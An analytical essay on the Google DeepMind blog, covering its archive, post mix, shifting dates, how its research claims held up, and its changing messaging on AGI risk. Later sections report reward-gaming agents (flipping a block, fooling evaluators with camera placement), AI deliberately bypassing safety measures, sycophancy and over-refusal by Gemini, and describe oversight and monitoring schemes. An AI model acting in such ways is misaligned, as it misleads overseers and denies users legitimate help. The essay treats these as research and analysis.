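# The Google DeepMind blog as a record of the lab's research and safety messaging

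## What is the Google DeepMind blog, and how complete a record is it?

The Google DeepMind blog is the official news and research site of Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models. Since 2016, the lab has used it to summarise scientific papers, announce products and agreements with governments, and set out its views on the dangers of advanced AI and what it promises to do about them. This makes the blog an obvious place to start studying how a leading AI company has talked about its research and its risks over ten years. But the lab chooses what to post and can change posts afterwards, so the archive may be incomplete and its dates may be unreliable.

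### The laboratory

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, as Gizmodo recounts. For nine years it worked alongside a second Google AI group, Google Brain. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, merged the two under Hassabis as Google DeepMind. In their message to employees, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis presented the merger as a way to make faster progress and develop more capable systems more safely.

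Hassabis ran the lab until 5 August 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he became chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that day. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice president and now reports to Pichai. Nobody now holds the title of chief executive, so news stories that call Kavukcuoglu the lab's chief describe his job, not his title. Employees told Fortune (2026) that the reshuffle brings the lab closer to the rest of Google.

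In its early years, DeepMind was mainly a research organisation with a few applied projects. It now makes the models behind Google's AI products, and since October 2024, the date of Google's *The AI opportunity*, it has also housed the team behind the Gemini app, the company's consumer chatbot. The blog's writers therefore work for an organisation with products to sell, which was much less true in 2016.

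### From paper summaries to product launches

The blog began at deepmind.com. After the merger, the lab moved it and its old posts to deepmind.google, first under /discover/blog and later under /blog, so an early post can be cited under three different addresses. The lab published one famous announcement on Google's research blog instead, in January 2016, when it revealed that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional player at the board game Go.

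A page of Google DeepMind's blog archive from the second half of 2016 gives an idea of the early mix of posts. Seven of the twelve are labelled "Research", and most of those explain a paper, or a batch of conference papers, to readers who already know some machine learning. One describes WaveNet, a model that generates speech as a raw audio waveform, and another introduces the differentiable neural computer, a neural network with a separate memory. Three posts are about work with British hospitals, and one publicises a practical result, a 40% cut in the cooling bill of Google's data centres.

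By 2018 health had grown into a major theme. A comparable page of twelve posts from that year includes six about medicine. One is about the transfer to Google of the team behind Streams, an app for doctors and nurses. In another, DeepMind Health, the lab's medical division, replies to a report by independent reviewers of its work.

In a listing from around the time of the merger, Google DeepMind applies the label "Responsibility & Safety" to a post on using philosophy to choose fair principles for AI. The merger announcement next to it is labelled "Company".

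In a directory of its website, Google DeepMind now describes the site as a balance between scientific publications and AI models for the public and for developers. The blog covers both, but recent posts are mostly about the models.

### What seven months of posts contain

The evidence for that is the blog's RSS feed, a list of recent posts that news-reading software can follow. A stored copy of the feed, last updated on 16 June 2026, holds 100 items. Of these, 71 have dates from 5 November 2025 to 16 June 2026, a little over two a week. The table sorts each of those 71 under one main subject, based on its title and its one-line summary if it has one. A post belongs under safety only if its main subject is preventing harm from AI systems or studying the systems for that purpose.

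| Main subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Releases of models, products and features | 30 | Gemini 3; the image generator Nano Banana Pro; the music generator Lyria 3 Pro |
| Partnerships, programmes and new offices | 10 | Agreements with South Korea and India; a research lab in Singapore |
| Stories about users | 10 | Liver-disease researchers; hurricane forecasters; teachers in Northern Ireland |
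| Research methods, results and studies | 9 | Training one model across distant data centres; a trial of AI tutoring in Sierra Leone |
| Safety | 5 | Control of AI agents; harmful manipulation |
| Retrospectives | 4 | Ten years of AlphaGo; five years of the protein-structure model AlphaFold |
| Content provenance and factuality | 3 | Checking whether AI made an image; a benchmark for factual accuracy |

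The five safety posts cover different subjects. In December 2025 the lab announced closer work with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for examining what happens inside its open Gemma models. A post in March 2026 covered research on AI systems that manipulate people. In June, one post announced a $10 million funding call, with partners, for research on the safety of many AI agents acting together, and another set out a plan for monitoring and restraining AI agents on the lab's own systems.

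The five safety posts make up 7% of the total, or 11% with the three posts on provenance and factuality. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, a December post on a partnership with the British government counts here as a partnership, but its title includes "prosperity and security", and counting it as safety would raise the safety posts to six. No reasonable re-sorting would bring the number of safety posts close to the number of product releases.

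These percentages are fairly good evidence of what a regular reader of the blog would have come across. They don't show how the lab divides its effort, because the number of posts depends a good deal on how the lab runs its publicity. Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that helps researchers form hypotheses, had a launch post on 12 May 2026 and then six posts about scientists who use it, all dated between 16 and 18 May. Gemini 3 had one post for general readers and another for developers on the same day. A safety team may spend a year on work that fills one post, or publish it elsewhere.

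None of the 71 titles announces an accident, a withdrawn product, a failed experiment or a reply to outside reviewers like the one from 2018. Posts with cheerful titles may still contain bad news, but the list gives little help to a reader looking for the lab's failures.

### Dates that moved and posts that changed

The feed has a serious fault as a chronology. It gives 26 older posts dates between 23 and 25 October 2025, although the lab had published at least some of them well before then. The clearest case is *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), about the third version of the lab's rules for detecting and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. The page is dated 22 September 2025, but the feed lists it under 23 October.

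The most likely cause is a technical change to the website that stamped old pages with new dates. The feed shows no posts between 25 June and 23 October 2025, then 26 in three days. A timeline built from it would wrongly suggest that the blog stopped publishing over the summer and then released many posts at once. The comparison above starts on 5 November partly to avoid this cluster. For a single post, the date printed on the page is more reliable than the feed's.

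The page date can also mislead, because the lab sometimes revises a post in place. The same framework post is still dated September, but it now carries the line "Updated April 17, 2026" and has a new section introducing Tracked Capability Levels, a set of thresholds for less extreme risks. The surrounding text still presents the third version of the framework as new, though it was published seven months before the update.

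The feed had no new item for the April revision of the lab's main safety policy, so a subscriber who relied on it would have missed the change. The entries just before and after the revision were about a speech-generation model (15 April) and a partnership with consulting firms (21 April). The count of safety posts also excludes the revision, which is another reason to treat that count as a measure of publicity.

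In this case the lab marked the change with a date and a separate heading. An unmarked edit would show up only in a comparison with an archived copy. Anyone who quotes a post as evidence of what the lab thought at a given time should check for an update line and, where the exact wording matters, find a copy saved close to the original date.

### What appears elsewhere

Much of the lab's technical safety work appears outside the blog. Since 2018 the lab's researchers have written on Medium, a general blogging platform, under the name DeepMind Safety Research. They also post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Its readers are mostly specialists, and the posts tend to be longer, more tentative and more open about disappointments than those on the blog. In August 2024 members of the lab's safety teams posted an overview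 of their recent work there, including how fast the teams had grown, which is better evidence of the lab's effort than its blog posts are.

A negative result shows why these channels matter. In March 2025 the lab's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, reported on the Alignment Forum and Medium about sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts a person can understand. The technique had done worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, and the team decided to give it lower priority. The interpretability post in the blog's recent feed announces the release of new tools, Gemma Scope 2. A researcher choosing methods would want to know about the negative result at least as much as about the new tools.

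The lab's podcast has longer interviews, in which the mathematician Hannah Fry talks to its researchers about their work, including alignment and the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks. Essays on AGI and society now appear separately at the DeepMind Institute.

The blog's annual reviews cover more than the lab. The December 2025 review is "Google's year in review", and the 2023 review, which Google DeepMind lists among its company news, covered a year of advances in AI and computing. The reviews conveniently summarize what Google wanted to highlight, but they are poor sources for separating the lab's achievements from those of other Google teams.

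Google DeepMind's research also appears on Google's company blog, blog.google, which has a section for news from the lab and links to the lab's own blog as a separate publication (Google, 2023). For example, the lab's website directory links to blog.google for AlphaQubit, a system that finds errors in quantum computers. A search of the lab's blog alone will miss such results.

Corporate explanations also tend to appear on blog.google. The best-known example dates from February 2024, when Google stopped the Gemini app from generating images of people after users circulated historically absurd pictures, such as Nazi-era German soldiers of various ethnicities. The next day, Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose division ran the app, explained on blog.google that Google had tuned the feature to show a variety of people without allowing for requests where variety was plainly wrong.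 He said the model had also become too cautious and refused harmless requests. The feature ran on Imagen 2, an image model from Google DeepMind, but the explanation came from another part of Google because the app's team did not join the lab until eight months later.

Google also announced its August 2026 change of leadership on blog.google, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Nolan reported the same day that the change came while the flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was running months late, and after the company had lost Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, to OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to Anthropic.

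## How well have the blog's research announcements held up?

Most of the lab's famous results have held up, though some of the wording used to describe them has not. The claims that lasted usually came from tests that outsiders set or could repeat, such as a public match or a blind contest. The disputed claims rest on comparisons the lab chose itself, material it kept private, or a strong word such as "discovered" for something it had only predicted. The lab also tended to drop the conditions attached to its figures when it repeated them, as it did with its 2016 claim about data centre cooling.

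### Data centre cooling

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described neural networks that learned from Google's past sensor readings, such as temperatures and pump speeds, to predict how efficiently a data centre would run. The system used these predictions to recommend settings. Google published the same announcement on its company blog as *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%*. That title is more accurate, because the text is about energy and gives no sum of money.

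The post first gives the reduction as "up to 40 percent", but later describes 40 percent as a reduction the system could "consistently achieve". The test took place in one working data centre, and the only data shown are a graph of a "typical day". Efficiency improved when the engineers switched the recommendations on and worsened when they switched them off. This is decent evidence that the system worked, but a single day is weak evidence of the average saving over a year or at sites with other climates.

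Evans and Gao also gave a second figure, a 15% cut in "PUE overhead". PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the total energy a data centre uses divided by the energy its computers use. A building that spent nothing on cooling, lighting or electrical losses would have a PUE of exactly 1, and anything above 1 is overhead. In *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption*, Google puts the average for its data centres at 1.12 in the year to mid-2016. At that level, the sum is:

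- Overhead after a 15% cut: 0.12 × 0.85 = 0.102, for a new PUE of 1.102.
- Share of total energy saved: (1.12 − 1.102) ÷ 1.12, or about 1.6%.

This calculation is only illustrative, because Evans and Gao did not give the test site's PUE. At Google's Singapore campus, which had the highest annual PUE at the time (1.21), the same cut in overhead would have saved about 2.6%.

A 1.6% saving is worthwhile for a company that uses as much electricity as Google. But six months later, in *DeepMind's work in 2016*, the lab's founders Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg (2017) described it as a "remarkable 15% improvement in the buildings' energy efficiency". Most readers would take this to mean that the buildings used 15% less energy for the same computing. That is impossible at a PUE of 1.12, because overhead makes up less than 11% of the total. The founders may have meant a 15% reduction in overhead alone,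 which would be correct, but they didn't say so.

The larger claim spread to other publications. Priestley, in *Google uses DeepMind AI for Autonomous Data Centre Cooling*, quoted a DeepMind speaker who projected a 15% cut in energy use across Google's entire fleet of data centres. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still reported a 15% improvement in overall PUE, which would lower it from 1.12 to 0.95, below the minimum possible value of 1.

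The lab's follow-up is better evidence than the original post. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Gamble and Gao (2018) reported that AI directly controlled the cooling in several data centres and that average energy savings had grown from 12% at launch to around 30% over nine months. They measured energy used per unit of cooling against each system's past performance. They acknowledged that keeping the system within narrower limits for safety had reduced the savings.

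Google's fleet-wide figures can't show how much the system contributed. The annual average stayed at 1.12 until the third quarter of 2017, then fell to 1.11 at the end of that year and 1.10 at the end of 2019. A 15% cut in overhead would lower the average by about that much, but Google was also adding new sites.

Evans and Gao had promised a publication explaining their method. Six years later, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, cited Gamble and Gao's blog post for the data centre work, which suggests that the fuller paper never appeared. The trials in the 2022 paper were much better controlled than the data centre work. At a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic, they alternated daily between the AI and the standard controller of Trane, a building-equipment company that took part in the research.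 The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These buildings had several chillers and less steady demand than a data centre, so the results don't refute the earlier figures. But 9–13% is a better starting estimate than 40% for what such a system might save in an ordinary building.

### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

The claim about AlphaGo was easier to check. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the January 2016 announcement, reported that the program had won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs and beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. One neural network suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The match against Fan took place behind closed doors, but the post also announced a match in Seoul that March against Lee Sedol, whom it called the top player of the previous decade. That match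 would be public, so the lab could not have hidden a defeat.

AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. It lost game four, playing badly after Lee placed his 78th move between two black stones, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025). The lab's later summaries omit the loss. In January 2017, Hassabis and colleagues wrote only that AlphaGo had beaten Lee, and *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) dwells on AlphaGo's brilliant move 37 in game two without mentioning game four.

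The loss was an early sign of a wider weakness. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to exploit the mistakes of KataGo, a very strong open-source Go program. The attacking program could win even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move. One of the researchers learned its strategy and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help. The lab never released AlphaGo, so it is unclear how well the strategy would have worked against it. AlphaGo did beat Lee, but the January 2016 post's claim that the lab had "mastered" Go now looks too strong.

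AlphaZero, a successor that learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, had a weaker first test. In December 2017 it played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Critics objected to the playing conditions, and AlphaZero may have had a hardware advantage, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. The lab had published only ten of the games.

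A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported a far more thorough test in *AlphaZero*. They gave Stockfish the hardware used in a leading computer chess championship, allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, and played 1,000 games. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. Counting a draw as half a point, it scored about 57%, down from 64% in the first match. It also won matches from set openings and against newer versions of Stockfish, and the lab released 210 of the chess games. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that the hardware comparison was still imperfect, but the basic claim held up.

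DeepMind's blog described AlphaZero as able to master three games and "potentially" any game in which both players can see the full state of play. By 2026 Hassabis had dropped "potentially" and credited AlphaZero with mastering any two-player game of this kind.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape in the laboratory can take years, so biologists have long tried to predict it from the sequence of amino acids. A contest called CASP tests their methods every two years. Teams receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and independent scientists compare the teams' predictions with the laboratory results.

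DeepMind's AlphaFold came first of 98 entries in a 2018 contest to predict protein structures. In one part of the contest, it accurately predicted the structures of 25 of 43 proteins, against three for the runner-up, according to press reports quoted in *For more details, see AlphaFold* (2018). The lab's own post, *AlphaFold* (Senior, Jumper and Hassabis, 2022), was fairly modest, describing "significant progress" and a lot more work to do. The post is dated January 2022 but calls the 2018 contest "this year's", which is another example of the blog's unreliable dates.

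In November 2020, after the next contest, DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". The contest's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids placed close to their correct positions. A score of about 90 is comparable to laboratory results. AlphaFold 2, the new version, had a median score of 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest category of proteins.

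CASP's organisers also used the word "solution", but with clearer limits. Their *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could 'revolutionise' medical research* (2020) reported that about two thirds of the predictions reached laboratory accuracy and most of the rest were somewhat less accurate. Andriy Kryshtafovych, one of the organisers, called the problem "largely solved for single proteins".

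In the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a doctoral student who attended the contest calculated a mean error of 3.8 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre), while DeepMind had given about 1.6. Both figures can be right, because DeepMind derived its figure from the median score, and a few badly misplaced sections can raise a mean considerably. The student still considered the breakthrough undeniable. One research group that had worked on a membrane protein for about two years solved its structure within hours using AlphaFold's prediction.

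The "solution" was a way to predict the final shape of most single proteins. It did not explain how a chain reaches that shape, and it relied on the sequences of related proteins as well as the protein's own. Near the end of its post, DeepMind gave a fair idea of what else remained to be solved, including how proteins form complexes and how they interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules.

The lab published AlphaFold's method and code in 2021, which let other scientists test the system on their own proteins, and later released a database of predicted structures for nearly all catalogued proteins. In 2024 Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Hassabis says more than 3 million researchers use the database. He also wrote that the lab had "folded" all 200 million proteins known to science, which blurs the difference between a predicted structure and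 one confirmed by experiment.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, addressed several of the gaps by modelling proteins together with other molecules, but this time the lab withheld the code. *Nature* published the paper with pseudocode, an outline of the program that a computer can't run, and scientists could use the system only through a website. Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024) reported that the site barred commercial work and restricted which small molecules users could test. In an open letter, researchers objected that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months and that peer reviewers had not received the code despite "repeated requests". By the end of May the letter had more than 1,000 signatures, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*.

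The company's explanation was partly commercial. According to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, it wanted to balance researchers' access against the interests of Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that uses AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, appeared to point to biosecurity instead, but ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* notes that DeepMind had never explicitly given that reason.

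The lab soon promised to release the code within six months, and did so on 11 November 2024, the date of Goddard's *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. Anyone could use the code for non-commercial work, but only academics could get the trained model, and they had to apply for it. The critics had mainly complained that they couldn't properly check the results, not that the results were wrong. The release addressed much of that complaint for academics but little of it for companies.

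### Crystals and chip layouts

The lab's materials research drew a more basic objection. In November 2023 Merchant and Cubuk announced *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* on the blog. Their system, GNoME, had proposed 2.2 million new crystals, which they described as equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge. The lab calculated that about 380,000 were stable, meaning they should not break down into other compounds. Outside researchers had independently made 736 of them.

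Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials scientists, examined the stable candidates in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024). They found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many candidates contained scarce radioactive elements, which makes practical use unlikely. They also argued that the candidates were proposed compounds rather than materials, because a material should have some demonstrated function.

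The lab stood by its paper and pointed out that other scientists had made hundreds of the predicted compounds. This is evidence that GNoME can identify crystals that exist, but it is weaker evidence of discovery, because the scientists made the compounds without GNoME's help. The blog's claim would have been sound if its title had said "predicted".

The dispute over AlphaChip is about whether it works as well as the lab claims. AlphaChip arranges the large components of a computer chip, trying to keep the wires short without crowding them. Researchers at Google Brain published the method in *Nature* in 2021. In the blog post *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), Goldie and Mirhoseini called its layouts "superhuman" and reported that Google had used them in three generations of its AI chips. Average wire length was 3.2% to 6.2% lower than in human designs.

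In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had tried to reproduce the method and found that a much older optimisation technique and a commercial program generally did better. Markov went further in *The False Dawn* (2023), arguing that the *Nature* paper had used weak comparisons and left out important details. He worked for Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, so he was not disinterested either.

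Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not run the method properly, because they had skipped the preliminary training on other chips, used far less computing power and stopped training too early. These are serious objections, since the method is supposed to improve with experience. But Google had not released a pre-trained model when Cheng and colleagues did their tests. *Nature* investigated Google's paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum.

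Google's use of AlphaChip in its own products is good evidence that the layouts are usable, but not that they are better than the best alternative, because outsiders can't run rival methods on Google's confidential designs. A test on public designs, with computing budgets agreed in advance, would do more to settle the question than another exchange of papers.

### The Gemini demonstration video

When Google launched Gemini in December 2023, it released a video in which the model seemed to respond to a person's speech and to live video of their hands. Google had actually given it still images and typed prompts, as a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg the next day. In the video's description, Google disclosed that it had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but not that the spoken conversation was staged.

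In one scene the model appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from a series of gestures. A Google post for developers showed the actual prompt, which contained pictures of all three gestures and a hint that it was a game. Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, replied that the prompts and answers were real and that the video illustrated what developers might build. The developers' post, which was public from the start, supports his claim about the prompts. But the video presented a possible future product as something the model could already do, and most viewers would never have read the explanation.

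### The Mathematical Olympiad

The lab disclosed much more about test conditions in its posts on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two 4.5-hour sessions. In July 2024 the lab attempted the problems with AlphaProof, which writes proofs that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2, which specialises in geometry. A year later it used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a general model that spends longer working through hard questions.

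| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 of 42 | 35 of 42 |
| Medal standard | Silver, one point short of gold | Gold |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Within the contest's time limit |
| Form of the problems | People translated them into formal mathematical language | The original wording |
| Markers | Two prominent mathematicians | The Olympiad's own markers |

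The 2024 result was impressive, but it was not a silver medal under contest rules, because the system had three days and a human translator, which students do not get. The lab disclosed both conditions on the blog, so readers could judge the result and see how much had changed a year later. In its 2025 post, the lab also disclosed that it had trained the model on a selection of good solutions and given it general hints about Olympiad problems. The Olympiad's markers graded the answers that year, so readers did not have to trust the lab for the score. When Hassabis listed the two medals in 2026, he left out the extra time and human translation used in 2024.

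## How has the blog's account of AGI and its dangers changed?

In 2017 the blog barely mentioned AGI. By April 2025 it said that AGI could arrive within years and that an AI system might deliberately evade the people in charge of it. Some of that change reflects new beliefs, but much of it comes from who was writing and for whom. Shane Legg, the co-founder who has signed several of the lab's main statements on AGI, has kept roughly the same forecast since before the blog existed.

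### General-purpose learning

In the January 2017 round-up, Hassabis and colleagues wrote that the lab's long-term research aimed at "general-purpose learning systems" that could work out a problem from scratch, and that it remained "a long way" from anything most people would call intelligence. They did not use the term AGI. They mentioned safety once, as a subject on which the Partnership on AI, a new body of companies and charities, would develop good practice. The founders' three aims for the year were better algorithms, social impact and "ethical best practice".

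The founders did not mention in the round-up that one of them, Legg, saw AI as a possible catastrophe. In a 2011 interview on the discussion site LessWrong, he had called it his "number 1 risk for this century" and given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. The round-up is compatible with that forecast, because 2028 was still eleven years away.

In October 2017 the lab launched DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit meant to help engineers put ethics into practice and help the public anticipate AI's effects. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick announced it on the blog and listed six research themes. Most concerned AI's effects on society, in areas such as privacy, fairness and the economy, and one covered misuse and unintended consequences. The unit's outside advisers included Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligent machines.

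The philosopher Iason Gabriel joined the lab that year. People who thought about AI risk then fell into two camps, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. 虎嗅网's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel：AI发展需哲学视角与伦理框架* (2026), a Chinese account of Gabriel's career, reports that the "safety" camp expected AGI soon and feared that it would pursue the wrong goals, while the "ethics" camp thought this fear distracted people from present harms, such as biased algorithms. The lab published work in both traditions, so the danger a post describes depends a good deal on which group wrote it.

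### The block-stacking agent

The safety researchers' early posts were mostly about small technical problems. In *Specification gaming* (April 2020), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, including Legg, discussed AI systems that had satisfied the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its author wanted.

In one example, researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most numerical reward. They based the reward on the height of the red block's bottom face, which would be raised when that block sat on the blue one. The height counted only when the arm was not touching the block, so the agent could not earn the reward by holding the block in the air.

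The agent flipped the red block over and left it on the table. If each block has height *h*, and the small studs on top are ignored, the bottom face of the red block has these heights:

- Right way up on the table: 0
- Right way up on the blue block: *h*
- Upside down on the table: *h*

The reward didn't depend on which way up the red block was, or on the blue block at all, so flipping the red block earned about as much as stacking it and was much easier. A designer could close this loophole by checking both, but only if they thought of it.

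Asking people to judge the result does not remove the problem. Krakovna and colleagues described another agent that learned to hover its gripper between the camera and an object, so that human evaluators thought it had grasped the object. They expected such failures to become more serious as AI systems got better at finding solutions. The argument does not depend on a forecast about AGI, and a sceptical reader can check it against the examples.

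### Language models and Gato

The ethics researchers led the blog's discussion of risk when the lab turned to large language models. In December 2021 the lab announced Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), together with a paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues on the harms such models could cause. They identified 21 risks in six groups:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language;
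- leaks of private or dangerous information;
- misinformation;
- malicious use;
- harms from treating a conversational system as if it were human;
- damage to jobs, fair access and the environment.

None of the 21 risks was an AI system pursuing its own goals. The list was sensible for a model that only produced text, and it has held up. It appeared a year before ChatGPT, and 虎嗅网 reports that later events confirmed the team's warnings about bias, false information and misplaced trust.

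The May 2022 blog post on Gato returned to the question of AGI without using the term. Gato was a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Scott Reed and colleagues trained it on 604 tasks, largely by having it imitate specialised agents. On more than 450 of the tasks, it reached at least half the expert's score.

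Nando de Freitas, one of the Gato researchers, wrote on Twitter that "The Game is Over!", meaning that reaching AGI was now a matter of making models like Gato larger, more efficient and safer, with better memory and more kinds of data. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that scale would not supply what these models lacked. The disagreement was mainly about whether learning many tasks makes a system better at new ones. Gato gave limited evidence of that, and half of an expert's score is a low bar for success on a task. Larger general models have since far surpassed Gato, which supports de Freitas on the value of scale. The lab did not claim on the blog that Gato was a step to AGI, but Reed and colleagues did mention in their paper that generalist agents might make AGI safety harder.

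### From present harms to extreme ones

In May 2023, a month after the merger with Google Brain, Toby Shevlane's blog post *An early warning system for novel AI risks* focused on catastrophic harm. Shevlane and co-authors from several universities, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, deceiving people or helping to make weapons, and for a tendency to use them to cause harm. A model with these abilities but no such tendency would still be dangerous, because a person might misuse it. The lab's Frontier Safety Framework later made testing for dangerous abilities company policy.

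Days after the post, Hassabis and Legg signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was much blunter than anything on the lab's blog at the time.

The ethics researchers were also writing about more capable systems by then. In *The ethics of advanced AI assistants* (April 2024), Gabriel and Arianna Manzini looked at assistants that plan and act for a user as well as answer questions. They discussed how such assistants might manipulate people or make them emotionally dependent, and what could happen when millions of assistants interact. Gabriel's team treated alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant could do exactly what its user wants and still be misaligned, for example by helping the user harm someone else.

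By this point the two camps had more in common. 虎嗅网 reports that Gabriel describes flattery by chatbots as a hijacking of social rewards, in which a system trained to win users' approval learns that praising them is the most efficient way to get it. The Lego problem was similar, except that the system was rewarded for the height of a block instead of for approval. According to the same account, the work influenced how Google trains Gemini.

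### The April 2025 post

The blog's fullest statement on AGI is *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), by four leaders of the lab's safety, security and AGI work, including Legg, who had co-signed the 2017 round-up. They defined AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" and wrote that it could be here "within the coming years".

The post and the paper it introduced name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, accidents and structural risks. Both concentrate on misuse, which is deliberate harm by a person, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues a goal that people did not intend. Structural risks arise from the conflicting incentives of many people, organisations or AI systems.

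The lab would counter misuse mainly by limiting access to dangerous abilities. It would test its models for these abilities, restrict who could use them, and protect the models' weights (their trained parameters) from theft, since a thief could remove the safeguards.

Misalignment is harder to deal with, because the developer may not know that anything is wrong. Dragan and colleagues gave the example of an AI system that is asked to buy cinema tickets and hacks the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. They also described a worse case, in which a system knows that its goals differ from its instructions and deliberately tries to bypass the safety measures.

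The lab's first remedy was "amplified oversight", using AI to help people judge an AI's work. In one version, AI systems debate an answer so that a person can spot its flaws more easily. The lab would then train the model on those judgements, across enough different situations that it also behaves well in unfamiliar ones. If this failed, a second AI system would monitor the first and block or report any action it was unsure about.

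Dragan and colleagues also proposed making AI systems easier to understand. One method, called MONA, trains a system to choose each step based on whether an overseer approves of it, rather than on where a long sequence of steps leads. This gives the system less incentive to learn elaborate plans that the overseer can't follow, but it may also miss good plans that people don't recognise. Their example was AlphaGo's move 37, which even expert players did not appreciate at first.

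These remedies depend on one another. A monitor adds little protection if it has the same blind spots as the system it monitors, and debate helps only if honest arguments are easier to defend than dishonest ones. Dragan and colleagues acknowledged that many problems remained open, but the post is too short for readers to judge how serious they are.

### The post and its paper

The paper behind the post received more alarming coverage. Nolan, in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, quoted the paper's reference to existential risks that "permanently destroy humanity". The blog post includes neither those words nor the date 2030, and it describes benefits to medicine, education and science before mentioning any danger.

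But Fortune's headline made the difference look larger than it was. The passage about destroying humanity uses extinction as a clear example of "severe harm", in a discussion of what that term covers. It gives no probability, and Nolan noted that the researchers did not specify how AGI might cause extinction. They were "highly uncertain" about timing but found it "plausible" that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030, which is a reason to prepare but a much weaker claim than a prediction.

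The paper also dealt with a more capable system than the post's definition suggests. It focused on AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a level taken from the lab's earlier "Levels of AGI" framework. An AI that equalled an ordinary person at most cognitive tasks would meet the post's definition but fall well short of the paper's. The paper's forecast date therefore applies to the more capable system, not to AGI as the post defines it.

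Some critics thought even the paper was inadequate. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called it an "admirable effort" but said much more was needed. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's social effects, objected that AGI was too loosely defined for scientific evaluation. A Google spokesperson replied that the proposed safeguards could apply under several definitions. This is a fair defence of the safeguards, since a monitor may be useful whether or not anyone calls the system AGI, but the timeline still means little without a definition.

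Unlike the blog post, the paper also criticised competitors. According to Nolan, the researchers thought Anthropic gave too little attention to training, oversight and security, and OpenAI focused too much on alignment research. As with Gato, the lab kept its more contentious material for specialists.

### AGI in 2026

In March 2026 the lab published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI. It divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including memory, reasoning, attention and social understanding, and compares an AI system's results on each with those of a broad sample of adults. This produces a profile instead of a single score. A model might beat nearly everyone at reasoning and still be poor at learning from new experience, which an average would hide.

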